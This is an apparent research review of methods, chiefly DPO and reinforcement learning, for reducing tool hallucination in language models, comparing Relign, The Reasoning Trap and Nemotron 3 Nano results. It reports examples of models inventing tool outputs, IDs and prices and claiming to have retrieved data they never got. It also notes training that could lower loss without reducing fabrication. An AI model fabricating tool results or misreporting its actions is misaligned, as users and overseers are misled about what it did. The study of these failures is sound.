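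In the turn-end pair, if the model already ends its turn 90 percent of the time, the log-probability of the turn-end token can rise by only 0.105, so nearly all of a gap of 5 has to come from lowering the log-probability of the rejected response. Training could do that by making the digits 148.20 less likely, and the model might then write 151.30 instead. This would lower the loss without reducing fabrication. A developer can avoid this by ending the rejected response where the invented reply begins, or by using many different invented prices.

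Responses that span several turns also contain real tool outputs. The developer has to leave these out when computing the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, or DPO will make the real outputs more or less likely depending on which response they appear in.

### Relign's pairs and training data

Xu and colleagues first posted their method, Relign, in December 2024. It targets the four kinds of faulty call from the Apple example, not invented tool results. The researchers class two of them as tool selection hallucination (the wrong tool or a needless repeat) and two as tool usage hallucination (a bad format or invented arguments).

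Relign is based on the premise that a model with no alternative to calling a tool will call one even when it can't do so correctly. It therefore adds two actions: ChangeTools, for when the available tools don't fit the task, and TalkToUser, for when the user hasn't supplied a value the tool needs.

To teach these actions, the researchers took 10,000 tasks from ToolBench. They left 4,000 unchanged, replaced the tools in 3,000, and removed necessary information from the other 3,000. Fine-tuning on the results taught the model when to use each action.

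For the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model attempted the same tasks, with ten samples in each round. GPT-4o sorted the sampled steps into between 14,000 and 19,000 preference pairs per model. In some pairs, the preferred step is a correct tool call and the rejected step is giving up, which should keep the model from avoiding tools altogether.

The test, RelyToolBench, has 348 solvable tasks, 262 tasks with missing information and 348 with unsuitable tools. The table shows the rate of faulty calls and the reliable pass rate, which is the share of tasks passed minus the share whose answers use a faulty call.

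| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: faulty calls | Llama-3.1-8B: reliable passes | Qwen2.5-7B: faulty calls | Qwen2.5-7B: reliable passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool training | 50.8% | 65.3% | 49.2% | 65.1% |
| Relign's fine-tuning only | 23.4% | 69.6% | 25.7% | 67.5% |
| DPO only | 46.1% | 66.3% | 45.4% | 67.9% |
| Both losses at once | 17.7% | 73.7% | 24.7% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO (Relign) | 14.6% | 77.2% | 17.6% | 73.0% |

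Fine-tuning accounts for most of the reduction in faulty calls. DPO alone did little for these two models, probably because they rarely asked the user or changed tools before fine-tuning taught them to, and DPO can't easily teach a response the model rarely produces. After fine-tuning, DPO lowered the rate by another 8 to 9 points. DPO had a larger effect on ToolLLaMA, an older 7B model, where DPO alone lowered the rate from 56.5 to 41.1 percent and the full method lowered it to 18.3 percent.

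Xu and colleagues also report a utility score, which adds 20 points for a solved task and subtracts up to 10 for unnecessary calls and another 10 for a hallucination. Relign raised this score for all three models, partly because they made fewer calls. ToolLLaMA went from 3.7 calls per task to 0.9.

Making fewer tool calls could artificially lower the hallucination rate, because a task without calls counts as zero. But making no call is usually right on the 610 unsolvable tasks, and the researchers also report improvements on the solvable ones. GPT-4o both sorted the training pairs and scored the test, so the models may have learned its particular judgements. In a check of 150 cases, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 139.

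### Does Relign test invented results?

Xu and colleagues observe that models that make many faulty tool calls tend to hallucinate an answer instead of admitting failure. They rank whole attempts with success first, failure second and a hallucinated result last. But the training pairs rank individual steps, and the evaluator checks tool calls for faults.

The reliable pass rate comes closest to measuring invented results. When a successful attempt contains a faulty call, GPT-4o checks whether the final answer uses what that call returned. For Llama-3.1-8B, answers that used the output of a faulty call fell from 17.3 to 10.5 percent of tasks.

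This check can miss fabrication. If the model makes a faulty call, ignores the reply and invents a share price, the answer has no connection to the call's result, so GPT-4o's instructions lead it to respond "Irrelevant". The attempt then doesn't count as hallucinated. The check also isn't applied to attempts with a correct call and an invented answer. The separate pass judgement might catch either case, but it wouldn't identify fabrication as the cause.

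In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a translated document without saying which project it belongs to. Before Relign, the model invents the IDs "project123" and "job123". The test environment responds as though both exist, and the model tells the user that it has retrieved them. The model's report roughly matches the environment's response, so the error is the invented IDs. After Relign, the model tries to list the projects, finds that an access token is missing, and turns to the user. That is a good response to a failed call, but a single example doesn't show how often it happens.

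### Reinforcement learning that raises the rate

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, test models on requests they can't fulfil, using a benchmark that covers 296 tools. In half of the tests, the user asks for a named tool, such as `get_restaurant_address`, but the model has no tools. In the other half, the user describes a task and the model has only an irrelevant tool. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from its own knowledge, so the correct response is always to say that the necessary tool is missing.

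Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was then trained with ReCall, a GRPO method for tool use, on synthetic tasks that all have a solution. The reward in the table is the model's score on held-out tasks of the same kind.

| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
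| GRPO with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, plus an instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, plus DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Hallucination also rose after GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that involve no tools. A developer who looked only at the trained ReCall model's scores on two other tests would not notice that it hallucinated more. Its score on a test of general instruction following fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 percent, and its score on a BFCL test of multi-turn tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5 percent.

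Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the factor most closely linked to the rise in hallucination. Both GRPO versions used the same data and reward, but only one had to reason in writing before each call. That version hallucinated more and also learned the tasks much better. The extra hallucination could therefore come from the reasoning itself or from having learned more thoroughly that every task needs a tool call.

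A comparison without additional training supports their view more clearly. With reasoning mode off and on, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 36.2 and 56.8 percent of cases with irrelevant tools, and in 4.1 and 5.4 percent of cases with no tools. For Qwen3-32B, both differences were about 4 points.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, offers an explanation based on rewards. On GSM8K, a response without a number earns no reward, so training never favours declining, and the model learns to answer even requests it should decline. This explanation fits the GSM8K result and the synthetic tasks, which always have a solution. It doesn't by itself explain the gap between the two GRPO versions, since neither could earn a reward by declining.

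### What DPO recovered, and its cost

*The Reasoning Trap* uses DPO pairs in which the preferred response admits that a tool is missing and the rejected response invents the tool and its output. When the tool is available, the preferred response calls it and the rejected response refuses. Unlike Relign, this training includes fabricated results among the responses to avoid.

DPO lowered hallucination by 34.4 points when no tool was available and by 28.6 points when the available tool was irrelevant, but the model still hallucinated more than it had before reinforcement learning. The reward also fell from 0.45 to 0.34, a loss of nearly half of what reinforcement learning had added.

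DPO may have partly reversed the earlier training instead of teaching the model to recognize when a tool is missing. If hallucination changed linearly with reward between the two GRPO versions, a model with a reward of 0.34 would hallucinate about 59 percent of the time with no tool and 76 percent with an irrelevant one. The DPO model did only slightly better, at 55.8 and 71.4 percent. Yin and colleagues saved a copy of the ReCall model every 100 steps, so they could compare the DPO model with a saved copy that had the same reward. If both hallucinated equally often, stopping reinforcement learning early would have worked as well as DPO.

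The paper describes the loss of utility as unavoidable, but it bases this on one DPO configuration and doesn't state the number of pairs or the value of β. Relign is a counterexample, though it was tested on models that had not gone through this kind of reinforcement learning. Its training didn't include the tools in APIBench. On APIBench's Hugging Face tasks, with the right tool descriptions provided, Relign reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of faulty calls from 9.3 to 6.5 percent and raised its tool-calling accuracy from 87.8 to 89.5 percent.

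The wording of refusals may contribute to a model's reluctance to call tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that standard refusal phrases in public training data made a small model much less willing to call tools on BFCL, even though its scores on familiar tasks looked perfect. Filtering out those phrases fixed the problem. The paper covers tool-use data in general rather than DPO, but DPO could have the same effect if the preferred responses all decline in similar words.

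### A small DPO run with better accuracy

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that a brief DPO run on an intermediate version of the model (31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion used per token) reduced tool hallucination and improved accuracy. This seems to contradict *The Reasoning Trap*.

NVIDIA counts any attempt to call a tool as a hallucination if the system message declares no tools. The training data came from 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, with 32 solutions from the model for each. The researchers compared these solutions under three conditions:

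- With no tools declared, they preferred correct solutions to wrong ones.
- With tools available, they also judged only whether the final answer was correct.
- In a separate set with no tools declared, they marked any solution that tried to call a tool as one to avoid.

This gave about 50,000 preference samples. Training ran for 50 steps of 128 samples each, so it used at most 6,400 of them. That probably explains why the researchers saw similar benefits with a dataset of 10,000 or fewer. They supplemented the DPO loss with an ordinary fine-tuning loss, weighted at 0.2, and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The fine-tuning loss should help with the weakness Cho and colleagues describe, because it directly raises the probability of good responses.

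| Test without tools | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Hallucination before | Hallucination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 80.88% | 84.58% | 1.25% | 0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.15% | 69.19% | 8.33% | 0.7% |

NVIDIA reports no margin of error. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 3.7 points means solving about one more problem per run.

Some of the accuracy gain may come from attempts that no longer end in a call to a missing tool. On GPQA, training eliminated these calls in 7.6 percent of attempts. If all of those attempts had failed before and the model now solves them at its earlier rate of 65 percent, accuracy would rise by about 5 points, more than the 4 points observed. On AIME25, the same calculation accounts for only 1 point of the 3.7-point gain, so most of the gain would have to come from training the model to prefer correct solutions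 or from chance.

The released model doesn't use DPO, because reinforcement learning achieved comparable results. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models invent tools. The effect may depend on whether the training tasks ever reward a model for working without tools.

### Can both results be right?

The two DPO experiments measured different behaviour and different costs.

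| | Yin and colleagues | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | Impossible without the missing tool | Solvable by reasoning |
| Correct response | Say that the tool is missing | Solve the problem |
| What counts as hallucination | Invented or unsuitable calls, invented results, direct answers | Any tool call |
| Rate before DPO | 90.2% and 100% | 1.25% and 8.33% |
| Measure of usefulness | Success on tasks that need tools | Accuracy without tools |

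On NVIDIA's tests, avoiding a tool call can help a model answer correctly, because a model that stops trying to run Python can spend the rest of its response on the problem. *The Reasoning Trap* uses DPO to teach the model to decline, and measures usefulness on tasks where declining earns no credit. If DPO makes a model slightly too reluctant to use tools, its score on those tasks will fall, while its accuracy on NVIDIA's tests could improve.

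The differences in definitions and data are therefore enough to explain the apparent conflict, but they don't prove that either method would behave the same way in the other setting. NVIDIA trained partly on tasks with tools available, but its two reported tests don't show whether the model became worse at using tools. *The Reasoning Trap* doesn't show whether its DPO model became better at problems it could solve alone.

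The models' starting points could also matter. NVIDIA had to remove a rare fault from a model that mostly behaved correctly, while Yin and colleagues had to reverse something their model did almost every time, which probably requires larger changes and so does more damage to related abilities. Applying NVIDIA's recipe to the ReCall model, then testing it with and without tools, would help separate these explanations.

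### Removing the downward push

Kong and colleagues tested what happens when training only makes tokens more likely. In an experiment called negative masking, they removed all the teacher's negative feedback from their on-policy distillation and trained the student on ALFWorld as before.

After 20 updates, the student solved 80.0 percent of the ALFWorld tasks but only 3.6 percent of the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. Of its 8,573 parseable calls on τ²-bench, 7,531 (88 percent) named tools that did not exist. These calls appeared in 726 of the 800 test transcripts.

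The student invented tool names, including `call_tool` and `action`. In ALFWorld, every call uses a single tool with an argument named "action", so the student may have written the argument's name where the tool's name belongs. Positive feedback alone can strengthen such a habit because it doesn't directly correct a token that the student already writes too often.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback's direction, because removing negative feedback also cut the total strength to about 11.5 percent of the original, measured on a fixed set of training transcripts. To attribute the invented names to the missing negative feedback, one would need to count them under ordinary distillation and under a version with both positive and negative feedback at the same reduced total strength. Ordinary distillation had already reduced success on τ²-bench from 41.5 to 11.5 percent after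 20 updates.

Another version of the training skipped the 5 percent of tokens whose probability had fallen most when the teacher itself was trained on ALFWorld. This removed about 41 percent of the feedback, nearly all of it negative, and raised success on τ²-bench from 11.5 to 29.9 percent. Evidently, negative feedback specific to one environment can damage behaviour in another. For DPO, this is a reason to draw rejected responses from varied tasks, so that the model learns to avoid inventing tools without also learning to avoid whatever else those responses have in common.

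### From faulty calls to invented results

A limited search found no experiment that trained a model only against faulty tool calls and then counted fabricated tool results separately, so it is unknown whether a method like Relign also reduces fabricated results.

Some carry-over is likely because a model that asks the user for a missing account number doesn't make the call, so it can't make up the tool's reply. Training a model to say when a tool is missing might also make it more likely to say when a tool has failed.

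But a model can also avoid faulty calls by skipping the call and inventing the answer, and neither Relign's hallucination rate nor NVIDIA's would detect this. Even a model that makes only correct calls can continue past the end of its turn, or invent a value when a call returns nothing.

*The Reasoning Trap* comes closer to a test, because its rejected responses include invented outputs and its benchmark can detect them. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes that it used the missing restaurant tool and gives the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In another, the ReCall model writes a call to a missing `transfer_money` function and states that it will transfer $500, but doesn't report a result. The judge labels both as hallucinations. The published rate combines them, so DPO's reduction from 90.2 to 55.8 percent could come mostly from fewer invented calls, mostly from fewer invented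 results, or from both. Relabelling the existing responses would show which, without new training.

*SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) also uses rejected responses with fabricated tool content. It trains vision-language models to reason safely through virtual tools, whose content the model writes itself. Gemini 3.0 Pro created each rejected response by adding an error to a good one, such as tool content that doesn't match the image. The 18,654 pairs also include other errors, such as leaving out an essential tool, so an overall improvement wouldn't show what the fabricated content contributed. The preferred responses also contain tool content written by the model, so the pairs train it to write accurate content rather than wait for a real tool.

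*From Proof to Program* (2025) describes a useful way to build more precise preference pairs, although it addresses a different problem, in which a model relies on code output instead of reasoning through a proof. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite only a passage that follows a block of code, and kept the pair only if both versions reached the same correct results, so DPO couldn't succeed just by favouring correct answers. Pairs against fabrication could likewise be identical up to the point where the model invents something.

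The preferred response depends on what has happened so far. A set for the Apple example might include these pairs:

| Situation | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| The model has just written a valid call | End the turn | Continue with `{"price": 148.20}` |
| The tool returned no data | Say that no price is available | State a price of $148.20 |
| The model has no price tool | Say that it can't look up the price | Claim to have looked it up |
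| The tool returned 150.75 | State a price of $150.75 | Say that the tool returned no data |

The last pair discourages false reports of failure. It would also help if the rejected responses included invented prices that happen to be correct, because the model should learn to avoid unsupported claims, even correct ones.

To test whether training on one kind of error reduces others, a researcher could train three copies of a model on the same number of pairs: one on pairs about faulty calls, one on pairs like these, and one on a mix of both. The test would count invented calls, self-written tool replies and unsupported answers separately, with the harness's stop rule switched off for the self-written replies. It would also include tasks with working tools, to check whether the training made the model less useful.
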